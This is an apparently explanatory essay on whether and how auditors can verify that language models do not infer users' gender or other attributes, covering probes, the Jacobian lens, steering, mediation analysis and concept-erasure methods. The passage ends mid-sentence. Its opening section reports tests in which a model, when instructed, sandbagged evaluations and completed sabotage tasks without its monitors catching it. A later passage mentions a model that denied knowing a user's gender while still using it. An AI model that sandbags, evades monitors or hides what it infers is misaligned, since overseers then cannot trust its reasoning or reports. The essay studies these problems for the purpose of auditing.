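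OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, reports that the model's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's system card, as quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, describes monitorability as how much incriminating information about the model's own misbehavior its reasoning contains. The system card calls the decrease "substantial" and reports it across most lengths of output, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. Astra can also better control what it writes in its reasoning. Forkast reports scores of 60.9% for Astra and 16.1% for Sol on a measure of this ability.

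Most of the evidence that Astra can evade monitors comes from tests in which OpenAI told it to. Under those instructions, it could deliberately do badly in an evaluation without being caught, and it sometimes carried out sabotage tasks unnoticed. OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides messages inside ordinary-looking text, and says that it breaks safety and security restrictions less often than Sol overall. The published findings concern misbehavior such as sabotage and do not cover guesses at a user's religion or gender. Still, they are evidence that a model may have made a forbidden inference even if its written reasoning shows no sign of one, and OpenAI concludes that auditors need techniques beyond reading that reasoning.

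New model designs may make this problem worse. Astra uses looped Transformers, which pass activations through the same layers more than once so that the model can do more computation before it writes anything. The safety experts who spoke to Fortune (2026) worried less about Astra's own reasoning than about other companies extending the technique until nobody can follow a model's reasoning steps.

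### Estimates that a model could put into words

If "represented" means that some method can extract the attribute from the activations, a model may fail merely because it retains the word "netball". Gurnee and colleagues' work suggests a narrower meaning, in which an estimate of the attribute counts only if the model is in a position to say it.

Their method, the Jacobian lens, measures how a small change in the activations at one layer affects what the model goes on to write. For layer ℓ they calculate

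J(ℓ) = E[∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t)]

Here h(ℓ, t) is the activations at layer ℓ and token t, and h(final, t′) is those at the last layer, at the same token or a later one. The derivative measures how much the second changes when the first changes slightly, and E is the average over token positions and 1,000 prompts. Multiplying a layer's activations by J(ℓ), then applying the model's usual last step for choosing a token, gives a ranked list of words. These are the words the activations tend to make the model output, now or later, averaged over many contexts. The researchers use the term "J-space" for the part of the activations that a small number of these words can account for. The J-space never accounts for more than 10% of the variation in the activations.

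The small part of a concept's representation that lies in the J-space strongly affects what a model can report. The researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of an item in a category, such as a sport, and name it. When they swapped one concept for another within the J-space, the new item reached the model's top five answers in 59% of trials. When they swapped the rest of the representation, which was far larger, the new item reached the top five in 5% of trials.

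In further tests, the researchers gave the model different tasks that depended on the same fact, either the language of a passage or the length of its lines. They then changed that fact in the J-space, for instance by replacing "Spanish" with "French".

| Task | Was the fact in the lens's word list? | Effect of the swap in one example |
|---|---|---|
| Name the passage's language | Yes | "Spanish" became "French" |
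| Name a famous author in that language | Yes | García Márquez became Victor Hugo |
| Continue the passage | Yes | None; the model still wrote Spanish |
| State the length of the lines | Yes | 46 became 65 |
| Continue a text with lines of that length | No | None; the lines broke at the same point |

The pattern held across eight passages for language and eleven for line length. The model used the fact in every task, but only some tasks required it to be in the J-space.

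An auditor could apply the lens while an assistant reads the netball note and writes its advice, and count how often "woman" or "female" ranks near the top. Doing the same with a sport that men and women play equally often would give a baseline. The lens needs no labeled conversations, so it can't memorize which hobbies go with which gender, as a probe can. A clear difference from the baseline would also be stronger evidence of an inference than a probe's success, because the lens finds representations that the model can report and reason with.

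The difference might not be an estimate about the user, though. After a model had read the single word "shark", the lens listed "whale", "fish" and "ocean", and "netball" might bring up "woman" by the same kind of association. The lens also lists words without showing how they fit together, so "woman" could refer to the user, a teammate or netball players in general. It handles single tokens best, so a multi-word diagnosis would appear in pieces, if at all. In roughly the first third of the layers, its output is mostly unreadable, and the researchers do not know whether the model or the method is responsible.

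Instructions can also distort the test. Gurnee and colleagues told models to ignore a concept while copying an unrelated text. The concept appeared in the lens more often than when they didn't mention it, though less often than when they told the models to concentrate on it. Blunter wording, such as "don't think about" the concept, suppressed it less. An operator who writes "do not infer the user's gender" into the instructions may put gender into the J-space, so an auditor should run the test with and without that line.

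The method's most serious limit for verifying a ban is that models do much of their work outside the J-space. Anthropic's summary of the research lists fluent speech, correct grammar and recalling simple facts among the things that don't involve it. Gurnee and colleagues cannot yet predict which tasks do. In the line-length test, the model broke its lines at the right point although no number had appeared in the lens. It might likewise adjust a salary figure or the tone of its career advice to a user's apparent gender without "woman" ever appearing there. With "represented" defined this narrowly, a model could use a fact without representing it, so an operator who passed the test would still have to show that no estimate of gender had changed the advice.

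## Testing whether an internal estimate changes the answer

Probes and decoders only read activations. To find out whether an estimate of the netball player's gender affects the career advice, an auditor has to change the estimate during a run, leave everything else alone, and see whether the advice changes.

### What it takes to represent an attribute

Machine learning researchers often call any set of activations a "representation". Philosophers of cognitive science usually set further conditions, and *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) turns three of them into tests for language models.

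| Condition | Harding's test | For the netball player |
|---|---|---|
| Information: the activations carry information about the attribute | A probe can predict the attribute | Easily met, because the activations retain "netball" |
| Use: the model draws on that information for the task | Make probes less certain of the attribute, leave other properties alone, and see whether the output gets worse | Does blurring gender change how often the model suggests nursing? |
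| Misrepresentation: the activations can get the attribute wrong | Correct the attribute and see whether the output improves | If the player is a man and the model treats him as a woman, does correcting this change his advice? |

The misrepresentation test is the most useful one here because it separates the effect of gender from the effect of the sport. The man's note still says "netball" after the correction, so that word can't explain any change in his advice. Career advice has no agreed score, so "worse" and "better" are hard to apply, but for a ban any change counts. If blurring gender stops the model from suggesting nursing, the model was using gender, even if the new advice is better.

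Philosophers disagree about the details of these conditions. *Representation in large language models* (2025) accepts conditions close to information and use, but drops the misrepresentation condition and objects to defining representation relative to one task. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) applies all three conditions to a small network that compares inputs. It suggests that when the network gives a wrong answer, treating two different inputs as the same helps explain the error.

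The disagreement about tasks matters more for a ban. Under Harding's definition, a model could represent gender when it writes a story about the user but not when it gives career advice. An operator could then show that its assistant does not use gender in career advice and announce that gender is "not represented". Users would reasonably take this to mean that the assistant never estimates their gender.

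### Steering, patching and removal

The simplest intervention is steering, the method Bouchaud and Ramaciotti used, which adds a direction to the activations:

h′ = h + αv

Here h is the activations, v is a direction associated with the attribute, and α sets the size and sign of the change. An auditor can get v from a probe's weights, or by subtracting the average activations for men from the average for women.

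The size of the change to the activations matters. Suppose activations average 3 units along the gender direction when the user plays netball and 1 unit when the user plays rugby. Subtracting 2 units from a netball player's activations makes them resemble a rugby player's along that direction, but subtracting 20 creates activations that no real conversation would produce.

Patching avoids choosing a size by copying activations from a matched conversation. Copying all of them would bring in "rugby" as well as any estimate of gender, so the auditor copies only the part along v:

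h′ = h + (v·h₂ − v·h)v

where h₂ is the activations from the rugby conversation and v has length 1. The auditor has to do this at every layer and token that carries the estimate, or later tokens may pick up the original value from earlier ones. Harding notes a further assumption, that the model represents the second user's attribute correctly and everything else as it did for the first. Nothing in the wording of the two conversations guarantees this.

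Removal deletes the part of h along v: h′ = h − (v·h)v. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) applied removal repeatedly to BERT, an early Google model that predicts words from the text on both sides. They trained a linear probe for a grammatical property, removed the directions it relied on, and trained another, until no linear probe did noticeably better than always guessing the most common label. Then they measured how well BERT still predicted words. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

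| Property removed | Probe accuracy before removal (always guessing the most common label) | Word accuracy before | After removal | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, such as noun or verb | 92% (32%) | 94.1% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of name, such as person or place | 94% (86%) | 94.0% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85% (59%) | 94.0% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83% (59%) | 94.0% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

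Probes could easily detect where phrases began and ended, yet removing that information did not make BERT's predictions worse. Across the six properties in the study, probe accuracy barely correlated with how much BERT's predictions depended on the property. A gender probe's 94% accuracy is therefore poor evidence that gender affects the advice.

The test also needs a control, because removing random information can change a model's output too. To erase grammatical relations between words, Elazar and colleagues had to remove 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions, and its accuracy at predicting words fell to 7%. Removing 738 random directions cut accuracy to 12%, so most of the drop can't be attributed to the loss of grammatical information. An auditor who removes the gender direction and sees different career advice should check that a random change of the same size has a smaller effect.

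### Separating the estimate from other routes

If, in a matched-user test, a model suggests nursing more often to netball players than to rugby players, the sport may have affected the suggestions directly or through the model's estimate of the user's gender. Mediation analysis measures these two effects separately.

Let Y(c, m) be the rate of nursing suggestions when the note mentions sport c, but the estimate of gender has the value that sport m would give it. Then

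total effect = Y(netball, netball) − Y(rugby, rugby)

direct effect = Y(netball, rugby) − Y(rugby, rugby)

effect through the estimate = Y(netball, netball) − Y(netball, rugby)

The total effect is the sum of the direct effect and the effect through the estimate. Suppose the model suggests nursing to 30% of netball players and 18% of rugby players, so the total effect is 12 points. The auditor then patches the gender estimate from the rugby conversations into the netball conversations, and the rate falls from 30% to 21%. The effect through the estimate is therefore 9 points, and the direct effect is the remaining 3. A ban on using inferred gender concerns only the 9 points.

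In studies of people, researchers cannot observe Y(netball, rugby) for an individual because they cannot swap a single belief. An auditor with white-box access to a model can at least approximate it. However, the split can depend on which conversations are patched. If patching the netball player's estimate into the rugby conversations raises the rate there from 18% to 24%, the effect through the estimate is 6 points instead of 9. An auditor should report both figures.

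Mediation analysis can also detect a violation when the answers match. If the sport directly raises the rate by 5 points and the estimate of gender lowers it by 5, the total effect is zero, so the model passes a matched-user test even though it used the estimate.

*What Kind of User Are You?*, a 2025 workshop poster by Chen, Wu and colleagues, the group that built the dashboard for Llama-2-Chat, applies this approach to several open models and tests the two links separately. To measure how the conversation affects the estimate, the group trained probes on synthetic conversations, then deleted single words from users' messages to see how the probes' predictions changed. Without further training, the probes also identified the gender of real Reddit users with 89.5% accuracy. A classifier using word counts did about as well in the PANDORA study, but it had been trained on Reddit comments, so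 the probes' transfer from synthetic conversations is more impressive than the accuracy figure alone suggests.

To measure how the estimate affects the answer, the researchers steered the models' activations while the models answered 120 requests. Steering changed the answers in the same way as stating the attribute in the prompt. As the researchers gradually raised the estimate of the user's socioeconomic status, the models suggested increasingly expensive items.

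This is good evidence that such an estimate can change the models' advice. It is weaker evidence that this happens in response to ordinary cues, because a cue may shift the estimate too little to matter. A note about netball might shift the estimate by 2 units, while the advice changes only after a shift of 10. Tests would then show that the note shifts the estimate and that a large enough shift changes the advice, even though the note has no effect on the advice through the estimate. In its workshop abstract, the group rightly claims only that the analysis "suggests" a causal role.

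### When the estimate contradicts the user

An auditor has a clear case of misrepresentation if a user states one gender and the model's activations indicate another. *Reading Between the Prompts* looked for such cases in 14,000 simulated conversations with three open models. The simulated users introduced themselves, some stating their age, gender, race or income level, then asked six questions about foods, drinks, hobbies or character traits. In some conversations, these topics fitted a stereotype of a group other than the one the user had stated.

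The probes were trained only on the introductions, so they could not have memorized which hobbies go with which gender. After conversations containing stereotypes that conflicted with the user's gender, Llama 3.1 8B's probe gave the wrong gender up to 38.6% of the time. The stereotypes affected Gemma 2 9B more, and they also changed its answers. When a user asked for something in which gender mattered, such as a story about themselves, the share of answers mentioning the stereotyped gender rose by 7.8 to 26.3 percentage points.

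The researchers then steered the activations towards the group the user had stated, which is close to Harding's test for misrepresentation. By the end of the conversation, the models rated the stated group as most likely in more than 77% of cases, and in every case for many groups. Their answers also mentioned the stated group more often. When the researchers steered too strongly, the answers contained only the group's name.

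An operator with a ban faces a different problem, because the users it wants to protect have not stated a gender. For these users, the researchers steered towards the probe's "no information" class, which should have made the models more neutral but generally did not. In requests where the attribute mattered, the models mentioned the stereotyped group even more often than before. Replacing one estimate with another was much easier than removing it. One possible reason is that the probe had learned "no information" from bland greetings, and making activations look more like a greeting does not necessarily remove gender from them.

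### Internal differences that the answers don't show

Attributes can also influence an answer by changing a second estimate, such as how much the user knows. An assistant might treat the netball player as less knowledgeable because of her apparent gender, and simplify its advice. Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, tested for such a link in two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3 8B. They averaged the activations for sentences such as "I've studied this topic in depth for years" and subtracted the average for sentences by novices. This gave them an expertise direction, and they scored each prompt by how far its activations lie along that direction.

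The models answered 2,000 questions about 20 occupations, with each question followed by a line such as "For reference, I'm a woman." Expertise scores varied with gender, race and income. The reading level of the answers changed with income but hardly with gender or race. The scores did not always follow familiar stereotypes. Gemma-2-9B, for example, gave high scores to Black, Hispanic and low-income users. Because the prompts stated these attributes, the experiment tested what the models concluded from them, not whether the models inferred them.

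Reading level is a narrow measure, since an assistant can recommend a less ambitious career in sentences of the same length. Fuentes and Mueller also cut the answers off after 100 tokens. The study shows that a difference inside the model can leave the reading level of its answers almost unchanged, but it doesn't show that the advice was the same.

In a second experiment, the models decided whether to hire candidates for an IT job. The researchers changed the names on 111 résumés to signal gender and race, and steered the models along the expertise direction.

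| Model | Hired with the direction subtracted | Without steering | With the direction added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 24.8% | 49.6% | 74.6% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 52.7% | 78.4% | 78.4% |
| Llama-3-8B | 41.2% | 95.3% | 98.9% |

Steering clearly changed Llama's decisions. But without steering, the candidates it rejected had a slightly higher average expertise score than those it accepted (0.17 versus 0.16). Steering along a direction can evidently change decisions even when ordinary differences along that direction don't explain the decisions the model makes without steering. A strong steering effect therefore doesn't prove that the model normally uses the estimate.

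Hiring rates did not differ significantly by gender or race. Fuentes and Mueller write in their main text that the internal signals behind those rates did differ, but their appendix reports no significant differences in the expertise scores either. For Gemma-2-2B, the four groups' average scores ranged only from 34.91 to 35.07. The case for a hidden difference therefore depends on the occupational questions. The hiring rates are also weak evidence of equal treatment, because the 95% interval around each of Gemma-2-2B's rates extends about 9 points either way.

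### What an intervention can leave behind

Hu, Li and Gao (2026), in *Tracing the Latent Threads*, tried to stop three open models from wrongly guessing patients' race. The models read sentences from clinical notes that mentioned a language or country but not race, then chose among White, Black or African American, and Asian. Llama-3.1-8B classified 395 of 537 White patients as Asian.

The researchers searched the last four layers for neurons whose output pointed in the same direction as a probe for race. They used probes trained on notes that stated the patient's race to find "direct" neurons, and probes trained on notes that only hinted at it to find "indirect" ones. Then they set the neurons linked to the wrong answer to strongly negative values and reran the models on sentences the models had got wrong.

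At the mildest setting, changing the direct neurons eliminated the original wrong label. Qwen2.5-7B then answered correctly every time, Llama about 80% of the time and Mistral-7B 75%. These rates slightly overstate how well the method works, because suppressing "Asian" leaves only two labels to choose from. Changing the indirect neurons left some of the original errors, even in Llama, where the indirect neurons for "Asian" had been more active than the direct ones. Hu and colleagues suggest that other parts of the network partly compensated.

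They also describe the direct neurons as more closely tied to producing race labels. The intervention may therefore have blocked the word "Asian" without removing the estimate behind it. That would help with a "not stated" claim, but the estimate could still affect a diagnosis or a recommended treatment. The study did not test for such effects.

### When changing the estimate changes nothing

Suppose an auditor removes the gender direction and the model suggests nursing to netball players as often as before. The model may not be using gender, or it may still be using it through a backup route. For example, if the model stores its gender estimate twice, as m₁ = 1 and m₂ = 1, and its advice depends on the larger of the two, the advice changes only when the auditor sets both to 0.

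The auditor may also have changed the wrong thing. *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (2025) warns that a concept may have several representations, or one that does not lie along a single direction. Harding suggests training many different probes and making sure the intervention affects all of them. She also suggests measuring its effect after each layer, because later layers can cancel it before the model answers. The auditor may also have intervened too late. Elazar and colleagues thought BERT might have used phrase boundaries in layers before the one where the researchers removed them.

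Removing information from a model can affect its answers on one task but not on another. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word BERT had to predict, removing information about where phrases end from its internal representations lowered its accuracy from 57.7% to 56.2%, while removing random directions lowered it to 57.3%. When the word was visible, removing the phrase-end information did not lower accuracy.

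The direction and size of the push also matter. Adding the expertise direction left Gemma-2-9B's hiring rate unchanged at 78.4%, but subtracting it lowered the rate by 26 points, so an auditor who tested only addition would have missed the effect. A much larger push can break the model. At the strongest setting in Hu and colleagues' study, 63% of Qwen's responses matched none of the labels. A change in the answers at that strength may reflect damage to the model rather than use of the attribute.

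An auditor can reduce these problems by testing both directions, keeping to the range that real conversations produce, and first trying the method on a model deliberately trained to use gender. If the auditor then collects the roughly 10,700 answers per version needed to show that the effect through the estimate stays within 2 points, and it does, the operator has good support for "not used" on that task. This support is better than matching answers alone, because it rules out effects that cancel each other. It still covers only the forms of the estimate the auditor found and the tasks the auditor tried.

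Such results cannot establish "not represented", however many there are, because an estimate that forms but doesn't affect the tested answers would produce the same results. That estimate could still affect the answer to the next request. In *Reading Between the Prompts*, users who had mentioned stereotypically Asian foods and hobbies asked models to name the user's race, and the models said "Asian" in no more than 2% of answers. But when such a user asked Llama for a story about attending a festival from their own culture, the story featured Korean street food and K-pop.

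## Erasing the attribute and checking what remains

When a probe fails or an intervention has no effect, the auditor may have looked in the wrong place. An operator can try to avoid this problem by removing the attribute instead of searching for it. Concept erasure changes a model's activations so that a specified class of classifiers can no longer predict the attribute from them. For linear classifiers, a theorem gives the exact condition under which this works.

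### Adversaries and repeated deletion

In early erasure methods, an adversary network learned to predict gender from a model's activations, while the model learned to do its task and make the adversary fail. But the model only had to fool that one adversary. In 2018, Elazar and Goldberg found that a classifier trained afterwards could still recover the attribute from the activations, as Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026) recount in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*.

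Elazar and colleagues' amnesic probing used iterative nullspace projection, a 2020 method that repeatedly trains a linear probe and deletes its direction from the activations. A probe's nullspace contains the changes to the activations that don't affect its output. The method can destroy a lot of information without fully removing the attribute. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, used it to remove part-of-speech information from BERT. After 20 rounds it had deleted 360 of the 768 dimensions, but a classifier could still predict parts of speech better than by always guessing the most common label.

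Deleting the direction a gender probe finds can leave gender detectable, partly because the probe doesn't isolate gender. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, made conditions as favorable as possible to learning only the intended concept, and the probe still gave weight to other features. Suppose one activation tracks gender and another tracks sport, and a probe gives them weights of 0.8 and 0.6 because the two are correlated. Two users who play the same sport but differ in gender start out 1 unit apart. Deleting the probe's direction leaves them 0.36 apart on the gender activation and 0.48 apart on the sport activation, or 0.6 overall. A new probe can still tell them apart, and deleting its direction too would remove the information about both sport and gender.

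For the same reason, probes are an unreliable test of whether an erasure worked. A new probe may beat chance only by detecting the sport, and the old probe may fail even though the model's representations of the users still differ in a direction that probe never used.

### The LEACE theorem

LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, calculates the edit directly instead of training a series of probes. Belrose and colleagues proved that three statements are equivalent:

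- No linear predictor of the attribute has a lower expected loss than the best constant guess, for any convex loss (one whose curve bends upward, such as a logistic probe's).
- The average activations are the same for every group.
- Every activation has zero covariance with the attribute, so none tends to be higher in one group than in another.

If men and women have the same average activations, no linear predictor can beat a constant guess under a convex loss. Convexity means that the predictor's average loss on each group is at least as high as its loss on that group's average activations. Since the two averages are the same, the predictor gives the same answer for both, and guessing that answer for everyone would do at least as well. Conversely, if the averages differ, a logistic probe can beat a constant guess by giving a small weight to the direction of the difference.

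Many edits make the averages equal. LEACE uses the one that changes the activations least, measured by the average squared change:

r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − E[X])

Here x is the list of activations and E[X] is its average over all users. W rescales the activations so that they vary equally and are uncorrelated. P keeps only the part of the rescaled activations that lies along their covariance with the attribute, which is a single direction if the attribute has two values. W⁺ reverses the rescaling. The formula therefore subtracts the part of x that is linearly related to the attribute.

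Take four equally common kinds of user and two activations, again with invented figures:

| User | Before | After LEACE |
|---|---|---|
| First woman | (3, 1) | (2, 1) |
| Second woman | (5, 3) | (4, 3) |
| First man | (1, 1) | (2, 1) |
| Second man | (3, 3) | (4, 3) |
| Average woman | (4, 2) | (3, 2) |
| Average man | (2, 2) | (3, 2) |

The groups differ only in the average of the first activation. For these numbers, W⁺PW(x − E[X]) equals (x₁ − 3) − (x₂ − 2) for the first activation and zero for the second. For the first woman, that is 0 − (−1) = 1, and subtracting it lowers her first activation from 3 to 2.

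Setting everyone's first activation to 3 would also make the averages equal, but the average squared change would be 2 instead of 1, and it would delete the difference between 2 and 4, which exists among both women and men and so has nothing to do with gender.

### What the theorem leaves out

In the table, men and women have identical values after erasure, so no classifier can separate them. But the theorem guarantees only that the two groups have equal averages. In the earlier example where the attribute is the product of two activations, both groups already average zero on each activation, so LEACE would change nothing. Multiplying the two activations would still give the attribute.

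That example also shows that the theorem applies to loss, not accuracy, since some linear rules get three of the four cases right. An operator who summarized the theorem as "no linear classifier does better than chance" would overstate it.

The guarantee is exact only for the data used to calculate the edit. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) applied LEACE to the output of four image models on photographs of celebrities, for 85 pairs of attributes. A linear classifier trained and tested on the photographs used to calculate the edit had an AUC of exactly 0.5. LEACE guarantees this result, so that test alone would show an auditor only that the software worked. On new photographs, linear classifiers averaged 0.54 to 0.55, depending on the model, and small neural networks averaged 0.86 to 0.90.

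After erasure, the amount of linear information about the attribute that remains in new data depends on the number of activations divided by the number of examples. Erasing the attribute from a layer with 5,120 activations would therefore require far more than the 2,400 conversations that might be enough to train a probe.

Even if the averages were equal on new data, an attribute hidden in the whole population could still be visible within a subgroup. Belrose and colleagues erased gender from BERT's representations of short biographies and had a classifier predict each person's profession. Its accuracy fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. The gap between women and men in how often it correctly identified their profession fell from 0.198 to 0.084. But when the researchers retrained the classifier on the edited representations, the gap rose to 0.158.

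He and colleagues proved that something of this kind is unavoidable if gender and profession are associated and linear classifiers can still predict profession to some extent after the erasure. The average activations for men and women can then be equal overall or equal within each profession, but not both. Stronger erasers have the same limitation. If the activations were completely independent of gender but still informative about profession, anyone who knew the profession could infer something about gender from them.

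Their medical example shows how such a leak can pass an audit. Hospitals might want to share the numbers that a model computes from chest X-rays, so that others can detect a collapsed lung, but hide whether the patient had a chest tube, which reveals past treatment. After LEACE, the best classifier predicted the tube from these numbers with an AUC of 0.80. Predicting it from the diagnosis alone gives 0.89, so the numbers seemed to reveal nothing extra. But among patients with the same diagnosis, where the diagnosis can't help, a classifier still predicted the tube with an AUC of 0.77.

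### Erasing against nonlinear classifiers

Belrose and colleagues suspect that no feasible method can stop every nonlinear classifier from detecting the attribute without destroying other information, unless the operator knows in detail how the data arose. In the worst case, the activations could hold the attribute in encrypted form. Researchers have since tried to match more than the average activations across groups.

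*Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (Saillenfest and Lemberger, 2025) deletes dimensions to make the groups' whole distributions as similar as possible. In the product example, deleting one of the two activations would be enough, since the other alone carries no information about the attribute. The method assumes that everything about the attribute lies in a limited set of directions, and the operator chooses how many directions to keep. Deleting more removes more of the attribute, but also more of everything else. Because the distributions are matched only approximately, the groups' averages can still differ slightly, so one version of the method applies a form of LEACE first. The paper describes nonlinear erasure as still largely an open problem.

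In *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) measured how completely erasing an attribute affects accuracy on the main task. Their method, Obliviator, trains a series of small networks to reduce a measure of dependence that is zero only when the activations and the attribute are statistically independent. After each step, they tried to predict the attribute with several nonlinear classifiers and recorded the best result. On BERT, the best earlier methods left the attribute 8 to 14 percentage points more predictable than chance. Obliviator reduced its predictability to close to chance, but accuracy on the main task fell as it did so.

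Erasure reduced task performance less when Obliviator was given the task to protect, and on some newer models. It reduced performance more when the sample was skewed, such as when 80% of the happy tweets but only 20% of the sad ones were in African-American English. A careers assistant would have to erase gender before it was clear what users would ask next, and from conversations whose topics already differ between men and women.

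Simai and colleagues reduced the cost further. In their method, one network compresses the activations into a code, and a second tries to rebuild the activations from the code plus the person's gender. Training minimizes

reconstruction error + λ × dependence between code and gender

where λ sets the weight on erasure. If the second network needs to be told the gender but nothing else, the code has kept everything except gender.

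The table gives approximate results for the biographies. Always guessing "male" would be right 53.7% of the time.

| Model | Gender accuracy after erasure | Profession accuracy, new method | Profession accuracy, Obliviator |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 56% | 74% | 56–61% |
| GPT-2 | 58% | 70% | 56–65% |
| DeepSeek-LLM-7B | 57% | 76% | 50–70% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 63% | 81% | 66–74% |

These are good results, but gender can still be predicted 2 to 9 points better than with the constant guess. The researchers also ran each method five times and reported the run with the best trade-off. An operator seeking a certificate would have to report results for the version it uses.

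Simai and colleagues also prove that if the code is independent of gender and the reconstruction is perfect, no other code that is independent of gender keeps more information. An operator could easily misquote this theorem as proof that the code is independent of gender, but the theorem assumes that independence. The evidence that gender is gone still comes from classifiers that failed to find it.

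A second premise is that everything worth keeping is statistically independent of gender. An interest in netball is not, and the researchers acknowledge that in such cases the method cannot perfectly erase the attribute and perfectly preserve the useful information. In a simulation, they gradually tied one of three useful quantities to the attribute. The attribute stayed hidden throughout, but the method lost more and more of the quantity tied to it, which for the netball player would be the hobby.

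### Erasure inside a running model

Most of these tests used small or old models, and none used a deployed assistant. The researchers ran each biography or tweet through the model once, saved one list of numbers, erased the attribute from it and trained a classifier on the result. The model never had to keep working with the edited numbers, whereas an assistant would have to, and it would also still have the text.

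Suppose an operator erases gender from the activations at the last token of the user's message, halfway through the layers. The activations at "netball" are unchanged, and the next layer mixes them into the last token again. Simai and colleagues edited the activations after the last layer because, they note, later layers partly undo earlier edits by drawing on unedited tokens. But by the last layer, the model may already have used its estimate of the user's gender to favor nursing. Erasing gender there, with a method designed to preserve professions, could leave that preference in place.

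Concept scrubbing, a method from Belrose and colleagues, erases the attribute at every layer and every token. They fitted LEACE to the first layer's input, ran the edited activations through that layer, fitted LEACE to the result, and repeated this through the last layer. The order matters because each edit changes what later layers receive.

Belrose and colleagues tested scrubbing by removing part-of-speech information from models with up to 30 billion parameters. The 30-billion-parameter LLaMA needed 0.62 bits to predict each byte of text before scrubbing and 1.96 bits after. Removing random directions instead left the figure at 0.62. The largest Pythia model rose from 0.62 to 3.20 bits, which is worse than predicting each token from its overall frequency. Gender matters much less than grammar for predicting most words, so scrubbing it should harm prediction less. Belrose and colleagues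 call for tests on narrower concepts and tests of whether the model's behavior changes as expected.

Scrubbing still doesn't prove that the model makes no use of gender. The theorem guarantees only that a linear predictor can't find gender in the scrubbed activations, and the model's own layers are not linear. A layer could recover information about gender by multiplying two activations that each reveal nothing about it to a linear predictor, then use the result and pass on its effects before the next edit.

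A more basic problem with nonlinear erasers is that they can make a running model's text incoherent. Simai and colleagues inserted their method into Qwen2.5-7B to make its output less toxic, replacing the final activations with ones rebuilt from the code. Perplexity, which measures how unlikely a text is under the original model, rose from 3.44 to 2,807. Rebuilding the activations without changing the toxicity label raised perplexity by a similar amount, so the cause was reconstruction error. A larger code lowered perplexity to 10.9.

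In a test on Llama-2-7B, a single replacement lowered the rate at which new probes recovered the original gender from 78.1% to 63.3%, but their accuracy on professions also fell, from 56.2% to 49.5%. To get fluent text, the researchers switched to adding a correction to the original activations. This works for steering, but it isn't designed to erase anything, because the original activations remain in the sum.

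An edit that someone can reverse doesn't erase the attribute. After one simpler method edited Qwen's activations, new probes identified toxic prompts 71.3% of the time, slightly below the 71.4% that the topic alone would give. When the researchers reversed the edit mathematically, the figure rose to 84.9%, almost the 86.8% for untouched activations. An auditor therefore needs the eraser's formula as well as its output.

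### New messages, missing labels and legitimate uses

Later messages in a conversation can also make an erased attribute recoverable. An example from He and colleagues illustrates this. Suppose an activation records only whether two facts about the user match: whether the user is a woman, and whether the user prefers working in a team. If each has a 50% chance of being true and the two are independent, the activation alone gives no information about gender. But if the assistant then asks about teamwork, the user's answer and the activation together determine the user's gender exactly. An eraser could therefore pass every test on first messages and still fail on the second.

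Every eraser needs labeled examples and targets only the distinction those labels make. If the labels are "religious" and "not religious", LEACE makes the average activations of those two groups equal, but the averages for Muslims and Christians can still differ. If the labels are "man" and "woman", the theorem doesn't cover whether the activations reveal that someone is non-binary. The race labels in the tweet data are based on dialect, so erasing the attribute they mark can show that dialect is harder to detect, but can't show this for race.

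An eraser also removes too much. The ban covers only inferences, but an eraser removes a gender the user has stated along with one the model has guessed. An assistant needs the stated gender to choose the right forms of French adjectives, and it needs the user's sex when the right dose of a drug depends on it. The operator could switch the eraser off for such requests, but the certificate would then have to exclude them, and the operator would need a way to identify them.

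He and colleagues suggest the more modest target of accepting what a permitted fact reveals and removing only what the activations add. For the netball player, the operator would accept the 20-to-1 odds from the sport and try to remove any further evidence of gender. In the X-ray example, their version of LEACE removed the differences between the averages within each diagnosis instead of across all patients. Ordinary LEACE had cut a linear classifier's AUC for the collapsed lung from 0.91 to 0.73, while the new version cut it only to 0.87. After either version, nonlinear classifiers could still detect the tube within a diagnosis about equally well (AUC 0.77).

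This target is closer to a sensible reading of a ban, since the model doesn't have to forget the note. But the operator must list the permitted facts in advance, which is easy for a diagnosis and much harder for everything a user might say.

### Training the inference out of the model

An operator could instead change the model's weights so that the estimate never forms. Researchers have tried this with BERT, retraining the whole network with adversarial training and related methods. Akbari and colleagues tested versions of BERT retrained for a task and found that even the best earlier method left race or gender 12 to 14 points more predictable than chance. They trained new classifiers on the final activations, which is a fair check on what BERT's output contains. They did not examine whether a model that writes answers still draws the inference when it reads a new cue.

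Belrose and colleagues suggest building scrubbing into the training of larger models, so that a model never learns to rely on a linear representation of the attribute. They also warn that the model may learn to store the attribute nonlinearly instead, which scrubbing wouldn't prevent. As long as an estimate of the user's gender helps to predict text, training will reinforce any representation of it that scrubbing doesn't remove.

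Retraining an assistant to stop guessing can change what it says without stopping the guesses. The Gemma model that Cywiński and colleagues trained to deny knowing its user's gender kept using it. An auditor should therefore test a retrained model on questions where gender matters but isn't mentioned, using sports and phrases that were not in the training data. The association between netball and women is also public knowledge. A model that keeps this knowledge can use it to guess a user's gender, but forgetting it would make the model worse at answering questions about sport.

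### What a certificate could say

A truthful certificate has to name the model, the labels, the data and the classifiers, and separate what the theorem proves from what the tests found. It should state the result for linear predictors in terms of loss and limit it to predictors that read one token at a time, since scrubbing treats each token as a separate example. It can't say that the attribute is "not recoverable", because the assistant still reads the note about netball. With invented figures, the strongest sentence an operator could sign is roughly this:

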